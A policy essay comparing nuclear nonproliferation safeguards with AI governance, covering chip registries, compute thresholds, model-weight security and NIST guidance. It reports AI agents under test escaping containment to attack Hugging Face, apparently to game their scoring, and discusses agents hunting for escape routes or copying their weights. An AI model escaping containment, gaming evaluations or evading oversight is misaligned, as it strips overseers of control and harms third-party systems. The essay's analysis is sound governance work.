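A newspaper could print the main ideas behind the hydrogen bomb, but in practice every nuclear weapon also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments can therefore keep watching the material after the knowledge has spread. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through nuclear safeguards, which work because the material is scarce, slow to make and measurable.

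### What inspectors look for

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20%, and reaching that level takes an enrichment plant, typically with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature. A state has to make it in a reactor and then separate it from spent fuel, which is so radioactive that workers handle it behind heavy shielding.

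The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and a state would still have to enrich the material further.

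These figures allow for some waste, but someone could build a bomb with less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The threshold therefore partly reflects the agency's budget. Still, two inspectors can agree on whether a plant holds 8 kg of plutonium, but they could not agree in the same way on whether help to a novice is "meaningful".

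The IAEA also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors need to check the quicker materials more often to detect a theft before the material can be made into a bomb.

### Balancing the books

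Nuclear accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. Over a set period, usually about a year, the plant's operator calculates:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

For sealed items such as fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, the difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, it is almost never zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error.

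Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 60 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 64 kg. Its books show that it should have 70 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for. That is three-quarters of a significant quantity, but it may be only measurement error. The IAEA expects the error in such a plant's material balance to have a standard deviation of about 1%, which on 800 kg is 8 kg. Even if no plutonium had been diverted, the balance would be off by 6 kg or more, in either direction, nearly half the time.

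If inspectors set their alarm for a 5% false-alarm rate, it goes off when about 13 kg appears to be missing. If someone steals 8 kg, the accounts alone then give inspectors roughly a one-in-four chance of noticing. That chance reaches 95% only if the thief takes about 26 kg, or three significant quantities. At a plant a tenth of the size, the standard deviation is 0.8 kg, so a loss of 8 kg is obvious.

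Monthly accounting of nuclear material would expose a sudden theft at the large plant, but could miss someone who takes a little each time. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria. In storage pools, they look for the faint blue glow that spent fuel gives off in water, to check that the operator hasn't swapped the real fuel for dummies.

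### Undeclared plants and suppliers' lists

A state's nuclear material accounts can balance even if it makes material at a plant it never declared. Iraq accepted inspections of its declared sites in the 1980s while it secretly worked on enrichment elsewhere. After this came to light, the IAEA started a reform programme in 1993 that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports more of its nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to more places, where they can swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA will not conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use unless the state has accepted the protocol, but acceptance is voluntary.

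Supplier countries add export controls. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps two lists. One covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, and the buyer must normally accept nuclear safeguards to get them. The other covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools. Smugglers can also evade these controls, as the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did when his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

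### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine do now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Herzog (2025) credits "a robust nonproliferation regime" with containing the spread.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is at the centre of that regime. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together, despite the Cold War, because neither wanted more nuclear states. Members without nuclear weapons accept nuclear safeguards and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament.

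The other four nuclear states are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The IAEA still inspects some sites in India, Israel and Pakistan. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's conclusions there cover only the material and facilities under safeguards. The IAEA also inspects selected civilian facilities in the five recognised nuclear states, by invitation.

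It is hard to say how much of the difference between 25 and nine is due to the treaty. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of them did, although South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty. Of the four that did not, Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies and had less need of their own weapons. Countries that had already decided against a bomb were also the most likely to sign. The treaty probably helped by reassuring each member about its neighbours, but counting nuclear states cannot measure that effect. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too high.

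Iran's case shows how much IAEA inspectors depend on others for information and enforcement. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, when IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. Iran then began to abandon its commitments. The IAEA's accounting had worked, but the agency had no power over how governments acted on the results.

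### Stocktaking for weights and chips

An inventory check cannot reveal a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Inspectors would find no material unaccounted for, however precisely they measured.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. They are physical objects that an inspector can count, like fuel assemblies, and few companies can make them. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique identity, recording its owners in a registry and auditing a random sample.

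However, counting chips reveals much less than weighing plutonium. A company could use its chips for a secret training run from January to March and still have all of them in place when inspectors arrive in April. Chips also give off no radiation, so an undeclared store of them is harder to find, although a large data centre uses a conspicuous amount of electricity when it is running.

There is no fixed significant quantity of chips either, because a developer that can wait longer needs fewer of them, whereas a bomb maker cannot reduce the plutonium needed by taking longer. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations requires about 32,000 chips if it must finish in 90 days, but only about 8,000 if it can take a year.

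An inspector would therefore want to know what the chips had computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting chips and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter built into each chip to count its operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records and electricity data. Software can recognise AI training from such signals, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer could also split a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold.

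Ansari argues that chip meters need not be impossible to defeat. An IAEA seal shows that someone has opened a container, even though it can't stop them. A meter that reliably left evidence of tampering would serve the same purpose. That standard makes sense for a treaty between governments, which can respond to evidence of cheating, but it would do less against a terrorist group that needs to train a model only once.

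### A shrinking significant quantity

The IAEA has used a threshold of 25 kg for highly enriched uranium since its first glossary in 1980. Any equivalent threshold for AI would have to keep shrinking, because developers find ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln r years. That is about 2.1 years if the factor is three and 1.3 years if it is six. A 90-day training run that had needed 32,000 chips would then need 3,200. A fixed chip threshold therefore becomes less restrictive over time. The limit in the November 2026 chip rule is equal to about 750 H100s, which would need over ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. After a tenfold fall, the same number of chips could reach the same capability in about one year.

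Both rates are uncertain. The earlier estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months is equivalent to a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, but it comes from tests of language ability. The compute needed for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen might fall faster or more slowly. After five years, the same 90-day run would need about 130 chips if the requirement fell threefold a year, but only four if it fell sixfold.

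McNamara thought the cost of nuclear weapons might also fall, by a factor of two to five. But a cheaper centrifuge does not change the 25 kg of uranium-235 that inspectors look for, whereas a more efficient AI training method changes how much computing power they need to look for.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want a way to halt dangerous training runs worldwide. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), suggests lowering the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute. This would keep the threshold up to date, but it would also catch more harmless computing. Controls on chips can therefore delay a new capability, probably by a few years at most, but they cannot keep it scarce for decades, as controls have kept plutonium.

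### Nonproliferation for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the case for AI nonproliferation. It argues that terrorists and rogue states could use capable AI to cause mass harm, that the leading powers all have an interest in preventing this, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons, and that governments can keep the technology from such groups by tracking chips, protecting model weights and requiring model safeguards. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect these measures to restrain a rival great power, so for that they rely on deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

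The cyberattack tests described earlier support the first premise for hacking, but the evidence for biology is weaker. The second premise is plausible, but countries with a common interest can take a long time to reach an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

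The third premise is the weakest. Tracking chips can slow a group that needs to train its own model, but it does not stop one that downloads someone else's. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which also argues for nonproliferation, concedes that Chinese competition could disrupt the West's advantage in chips. The policy would then work only if China tracked its own chips.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons for rejecting the comparison, the first being that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while almost any business might use AI. They add that physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

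Controls on a general-purpose technology burden more harmless users, but they are still possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chlorine, for example, which has many uses too. The comparison with PhDs also understates the difference in scale, because a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas a developer can offer one model to millions of people at once.

Their second reason is that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that governments can stop people from getting. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced chips into China. TSMC makes most of the best chips, and ASML makes the machines TSMC depends on, but their dominance will not last forever, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. More efficient algorithms also reduce the need for the best chips.

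Khan's network did not make nuclear export controls worthless, so the smuggling is weaker evidence than it looks. The argument about time is much stronger. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls give the controlling country a "window of time" before competitors catch up. That is nearly enough to justify nonproliferation if the government has a plan for using the time, but not if the plan is to keep the capability scarce permanently.

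Their third reason is that nuclear weapons and AI differ in strategic value. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so keeping the number at zero is very valuable. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, and an old model gives a state little advantage. This is right about ordinary military and economic uses but fits terrorism less well. If a model can get the weapon customer from the opening example past the one step he is stuck on, a better model would add nothing he needs. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting lead, though they consider the idea unproven. Hendrycks and his co-authors are writing about that possibility, so part of the disagreement is about which technology to plan for.

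Horowitz and Kahn suggest that standards bodies and regulators, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, are better models for AI governance than nuclear controls. But the Food and Drug Administration is a hazard control, because it decides whether a company may sell a new drug at all. Someone can therefore reject the nuclear comparison and still want a government to approve AI models before release.

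### What AI could offer in return

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as inspecting it. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) traces both roles to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. States that give up nuclear weapons can get help with power stations or cancer treatment.

Several proposals copy this bargain. Under Belfield's proposal, countries could import the best chips only if their regulation of advanced AI met international standards. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, combines domestic regulation with sharing AI's benefits and withholding key inputs from countries that do not join.

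Supplying chips is riskier than supplying reactor fuel. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. No chip is similarly limited, since the same hardware can train a model to forecast the weather or to attack a power grid.

Remote access to a good model comes closer, because the supplier keeps the weights and can maintain the safeguards. But it makes the customer much more dependent on the supplier than buying reactor fuel does. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, so a country whose fuel supplier cuts it off has time to find another. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to Claude Fable 5 within hours of one letter from the US government. A country would want a firmer guarantee of access before it gave up developing its own models. It could also download an open-weight model a few months behind the best, so remote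 access has to offer more than a few months' lead.

The nuclear bargain has been hard to keep, too. Many treaty members complain that the nuclear states have not disarmed. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let India buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would face similar resentment if its leading members kept the most capable models for themselves, and would lose much of its appeal if countries could get the benefits without joining.

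### Lessons that do not depend on uranium

Some of the works Hatz reviews borrow concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, and others look for mistakes to avoid. One warns against leaving safety research until just before a breakthrough and relying on secrecy to provide the time for it, because Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

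Wasil and colleagues make a broader comparison of five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They draw some of the same lessons from agreements about very different things, so those lessons are less likely to depend on properties specific to plutonium.

An agreement needs some means of checking compliance, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. The United States rejected an inspection system for that convention in 2001 because cheats could still have hidden their work and because inspections could have exposed secrets. AI developers would have similar worries about secrecy if inspectors could see their code or weights, and governments will probably accept such access only if they think the danger is serious.

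The Wassenaar Arrangement can update its control lists only if every member agrees. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used this rule to block changes. The other members cannot expel it and have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. A control list for AI would need updating far more often than one for machine tools, so a single member's veto would do more damage.

Wasil and colleagues also found that inspectors rarely have the power to punish violators. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. A chip registry would not give inspectors that power or remove the veto.

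A good inspection system does not protect an agreement from politics. New START limited missiles, bombers and warheads, which inspectors could count on site. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022, although its missiles were as easy to count as before. It suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

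## Five AI cases under cybersecurity frameworks and hazard controls

An AI developer can lose control of a dangerous capability in several ways, and a rule that helps with one may do nothing about another. A foreign state might steal the weights of a model that could give real help with a weapon, or the developer might publish them itself. A customer might use a jailbreak to get past the model's safeguards. A foreign researcher on the staff might learn how the model works. An AI agent, a model with tools to carry out tasks on its own, might break into another organisation's systems during a test.

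### Stolen weights

A cybersecurity framework suits the theft of model weights better than the other cases, because the weights are a valuable asset and an outsider is trying to take them. A developer that follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework would list the weights among its assets, limit who can access them, watch for intruders and plan for a breach. But the framework does not specify what level of attacker these defences must stop, so a developer that can keep out only amateur hackers and one that can keep out a foreign intelligence service could both claim to follow it.

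Nevo, Karpur and colleagues provide a scale in a 2024 report for RAND on protecting weights. They define five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: standard operations by leading state hackers
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states

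Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report co-written by the company's chief executive, puts the number of distinct attack routes at 38. A foreign state that badly wants one particular model falls under Security Level 5 (SL5), where attackers have "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art", according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which suggests that developers can't get there on their own.

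Hazard control depends on cybersecurity. A government can license only the companies it trusts to hold a model, but spies can still steal the model from them. Suppose ten companies hold copies, and each independently has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them that year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With three holders, it is about 14%. A regulator could therefore reduce the risk by licensing fewer holders, or by requiring licensees to meet a particular security level, much as the select agent rules require barriers around anthrax.

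Neither approach helps much after a foreign state has stolen a model's weights. The developer can repair its systems, and a possession offence might deter domestic companies from using a leaked copy, but neither measure removes the state's copy.

### A customer with a jailbreak

The weapon customer from the opening example did not break into anything. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST, treats a jailbreak as "unauthorized use", the misuse of legitimate access, as distinct from "unauthorized access", such as stealing the weights. The Cybersecurity Framework mostly concerns unauthorized access.

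Its companion guidance on incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), may go further. It quotes the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes a violation of law or of "acceptable use policies". Asking for help with a weapon normally violates a developer's policy, so on a literal reading the developer should treat the jailbreak as an incident, investigate it and probably close the account. But the developer writes the policy and decides how hard to look for violations, so a company that never checks its logs will find no such incidents to investigate.

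Hazard controls already apply to the customer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to outlaw chemical weapons, and § 744.6 of the export rules forbids US companies from knowingly supporting such weapons. To prevent AI from helping the customer, a government would have to make developers vet their customers or withhold the capability. None of the four regimes generally imposes that duty on AI developers today. Even with such a duty in place, a patient customer could avoid detection by spreading innocent-looking questions across several companies.

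### Weights given away

When a developer chooses to publish its model's weights, downloads don't breach confidentiality, however many there are. Under the framework, the developer should still protect the integrity of the files so that nobody replaces them with a tampered version. Even perfect integrity protection would not stop the customer seeking a weapon from downloading the genuine model.

A hazard control could require approval before publication. US export law, by contrast, generally stops controlling model weights once they are published. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests offering a model by remote access first, to learn about its effects before deciding whether to release the weights. If the weights are already public, it suggests that developers work with hosting platforms to act against versions that people distribute for misuse, though this would not remove copies that people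 have already downloaded.

### A foreign researcher in the laboratory

Under the Cybersecurity Framework, the researcher should have only the access the job requires, regardless of nationality. The developer would also guard against insiders in general. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests requiring two people to approve sensitive access and logging what employees ask the most dangerous models.

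Under export law, whether a developer needs a licence to show a researcher controlled technology depends on the researcher's nationality. BIS has deleted the list entry for model weights, so much of what a researcher learns about a model probably needs no licence unless Commerce sends another letter like the one of June 2026, which covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A select-agent rule would instead require checks on everyone with access, including citizens.

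RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods that make AI systems better, which people can sometimes pass on through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report identifies 44 ways to gain access to these insights and proposes five security levels to match those for model weights. RAND considers insights far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, whereas a developer can gather its weights in one place.

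Export law fits this case better than cybersecurity frameworks do, because its definition of release already includes conversations and visual inspection. A cybersecurity team can block a large file from leaving the building, but it can do little to stop a researcher from describing an insight over lunch. An insight that makes training more efficient would also weaken any limit on chips. Both approaches are less effective once the researcher takes another job, because the researcher will still remember the insight.

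### An agent that leaves its test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

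For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary cyberattack, and the Cybersecurity Framework covers how a target should detect and recover from one. OpenAI's position was less familiar because its own test had caused the attack. Three months later, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the key practices, which are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order requires it.

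The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count as uninstructed. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident originates with the AI itself, while a cybersecurity incident happens to somebody's computers or data. An agent could also make a payment or operate a machine without permission, and neither need involve hacking.

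National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the ten practices. Before a test, the developer should assess the risks and start only if its leadership finds them acceptable. During the test, it should monitor the agents in ways they cannot interfere with. If something goes wrong, it should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, keep the evidence and tell anyone whose systems the agents compromised. Before restarting, it should check that its stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

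These instructions are sensible for a developer that wants to follow them, but they do not let anyone outside the company block the next test.

### Things that spread by themselves

Most hazard controls cover items that cannot act on their own, such as anthrax and centrifuges, so they regulate what people do with those items, including sending them abroad or keeping them in a laboratory. In the July incident, nobody decided to send anything to Hugging Face. A regulator would have learned from a licence which company held the model, but not that the test environment had a gap. Criminal law has a similar difficulty, because the main US hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer.

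Biological containment is a closer precedent, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory without anyone stealing it. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright, in southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators thought it had probably got out through leaking drains, which a check on the staff's backgrounds or intentions would not have detected.

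Laboratories assign work to one of four biosafety levels according to how dangerous the organism is and how it spreads. They layer protections because any one of them can fail. A researcher can handle a harmless bacterium on an open bench. An organism that causes serious disease through the air requires sealed cabinets and a room where air flows inward and leaves only through filters. Researchers working with something like Ebola wear a full suit with its own air supply or work through gloves in a sealed cabinet.

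The practices for AI agents have a similar structure. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to run each test on a computer that they discard afterwards, to limit communication between agents, and to let agents reach only approved parts of the network, through a monitored gateway. Developers can also plant "canaries", which alert them when an agent gets outside its boundary.

Some biological safety measures rely on weakening the organism instead of securing the building. After the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, scientists worked with weakened strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that needed nutrients they would not find outside the laboratory. An AI developer could likewise train a less capable agent for routine work. This approach is less useful for testing a dangerous capability, since the agent needs to have the capability being tested.

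If an incident happens during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. A developer that penalises only the escapes it notices might train its agents to escape unnoticed. Doctors face a similar problem with antibiotics, because an inadequate treatment can kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

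But containment for agents has to meet a harder standard, because a virus escapes through a leaking drain by chance, while a capable agent may search systematically for a way out. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the defences. The biosafety level also depends on what scientists already know about an organism, whereas many AI tests are meant to discover what the model can do. A cautious developer would start with the strictest containment and relax it as results come in, as laboratories often do with an unknown pathogen.

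The law requires laboratories to report releases of select agents, even those that harm nobody. The AI guidance has a similar category, the "near-miss", but reporting one to NIST is voluntary. A developer can still switch off an agent that runs on the developer's own computers. If the agent has copied its weights elsewhere, the developer again has the problem of stolen weights, although no person stole them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, want governments to prepare emergency plans for more serious cases, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system.

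The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Cybersecurity framework | Hazard control | What neither reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state steals the weights | Protect the weights and respond to the breach, with no set strength of defence | A licence could set a security level; a possession offence could cover leaked copies | The foreign state's own copy |
| A customer jailbreaks the model | Enforce the developer's own usage policy | Punish the weapon maker and knowing helpers; a new rule could require customer checks | Innocent-looking questions spread over several companies |
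| The developer publishes the weights | Keep the published files free of tampering | A new rule could require approval first; US export control generally ends on publication | Copies that people already have |
| A foreign researcher works on the model | Limit access to what the job needs | A licence for controlled technology, or background checks for all staff | What the researcher remembers |
| An agent under test enters outside systems | The target detects and recovers; voluntary guidance covers the developer | Containment and compulsory reporting, if a regulator adapted them from pathogens | An agent that has copied itself elsewhere |

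### A secure developer with a dangerous model

Premise 2 of the opening argument was that cybersecurity frameworks direct an organisation to protect what it owns. One test of this premise is a hypothetical developer at SL5 whose model could guide a novice through making a weapon. No thief can reach the weights, so any duty to deal with the danger must come from something other than a duty to prevent theft.

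The Cybersecurity Framework itself gives the developer a little to do. One outcome under its Govern function is that the organisation understands its external stakeholders and considers their needs and expectations about managing cybersecurity risk. A town worried about a chemical attack could be a stakeholder in the ordinary sense, but the outcome doesn't cover its complaint, which is that a perfectly secure product helps people make poison gas.

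NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI changes this less than its name suggests. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the December 2025 draft adds AI-specific considerations to each outcome in the framework and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. That would help a company decide what to secure first. NIST held three working sessions on the profile in spring 2026 and was still reviewing comments in November. It now calls the document the Cyber SI Profile.

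NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a much better counterexample to premise 2. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and it covers harm to individuals, communities and society as well as to the organisation. It also advises safely stopping development and deployment when a system presents an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one. A supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as one of twelve risk categories. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reports that the supplement offers more than 200 actions but concentrates on risks with existing evidence, because NIST thought speculative ones too hard to estimate.

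However, the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so the secure developer can conclude that its model is acceptable. The current edition is version 1.0, from 2023, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page stated in June 2026 that a revision was under way.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft offers the most direct guidance for the secure developer. Before training a model, the developer should describe who might misuse it, which steps they would need to complete and where the model would help. After training, the developer should test the model, have a capable team try to defeat its safeguards, and look for evidence that the safeguards work before relying on them. If the developer still can't manage the risk, it should consider changing or delaying the release. The draft also suggests leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after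 the tests end.

The draft even makes security a condition of development. If preventing harm depends on keeping a model secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should halt if that risk rises. This amounts to hazard control without enforcement, because the draft's guidelines are voluntary. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version since the second draft of January 2025.

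NIST's incident guidance is moving in the same direction. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told a NIST workshop in May that the current edition of 800-61 is for cybersecurity incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop's report in November, includes harm from misuse and malfunction among the incidents organisations need to manage. NIST may therefore add a second part to the guidance on such harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

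So premise 2 is roughly right about the Cybersecurity Framework but wrong about NIST's guidance as a whole, because NIST has plainly considered how a secure model could hurt strangers. Supporters of hazard control can still rely on a weaker premise, that these documents let the developer decide how much danger to other people is acceptable. But they then have to show why an outside authority would decide better, and it is no longer enough to say that cybersecurity experts have overlooked the problem.

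### Force, speed and the burden of proof

Ignoring NIST's guidance is not in itself illegal, although a contract or government policy can make parts of it binding. The National Law Review article predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The guidance could therefore carry weight in a lawsuit, but only after someone has been harmed. A hazard control can prohibit a sale or experiment beforehand and penalize a company that proceeds anyway.

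Hazard controls can take days or years. Commerce wrote to Anthropic three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while adding Novichoks to the chemical schedules took more than two years. NIST and its partners published guidance three months after the July incident, and the cybersecurity profile has been a draft for almost a year. A developer can adopt good guidance the day it is published, but is not required to. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond, so even a fast regulator may be too slow in an emergency.

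The June letter was both fast and arbitrary because one department could act without first publishing its evidence or a rule that applied to everyone. Voluntary frameworks give a government much less room to punish a company it dislikes, but they let the company judge its own model against its own tolerance for risk. The company's decisions need an outside check too, probably from auditors it cannot dismiss for unfavorable findings.

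Cybersecurity is usually easier on allies, because a company in Canada can adopt the same framework as one in California. By contrast, the June letter cut off customers in both countries, and licensing can slow legitimate research, as it did for some scientists working with select agents. But strong security also slows work, because employees will get less done if they need a colleague present to use a model or must work inside an isolated building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges this by calling for standards that AI data centres can meet while staying productive.

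The frameworks and controls differ most in who has to prove what. A laboratory must satisfy the select agent program before it receives any anthrax. Under the AI Safety Institute's draft, the developer gathers evidence that its model is safe enough and judges that evidence itself. In June the government restricted a model already on sale, and Anthropic had to argue publicly that other models could do the same thing. Under the draft, that argument would count in Anthropic's favour, because the draft considers only the risk that a model adds to what attackers already have.

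Neither the developer nor the government can supply all of the proof. The developer knows its model and controls the tests, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that the developer may lack the weapons expertise to interpret the results. Governments guard some of that expertise closely. It seems fair to make a developer show that its containment and model safeguards work before a risky test or release, when delay does the least harm and only the developer has the evidence. Once people depend on a model, a government that wants to withdraw it should have to give its reasons to someone independent, in secret if necessary.
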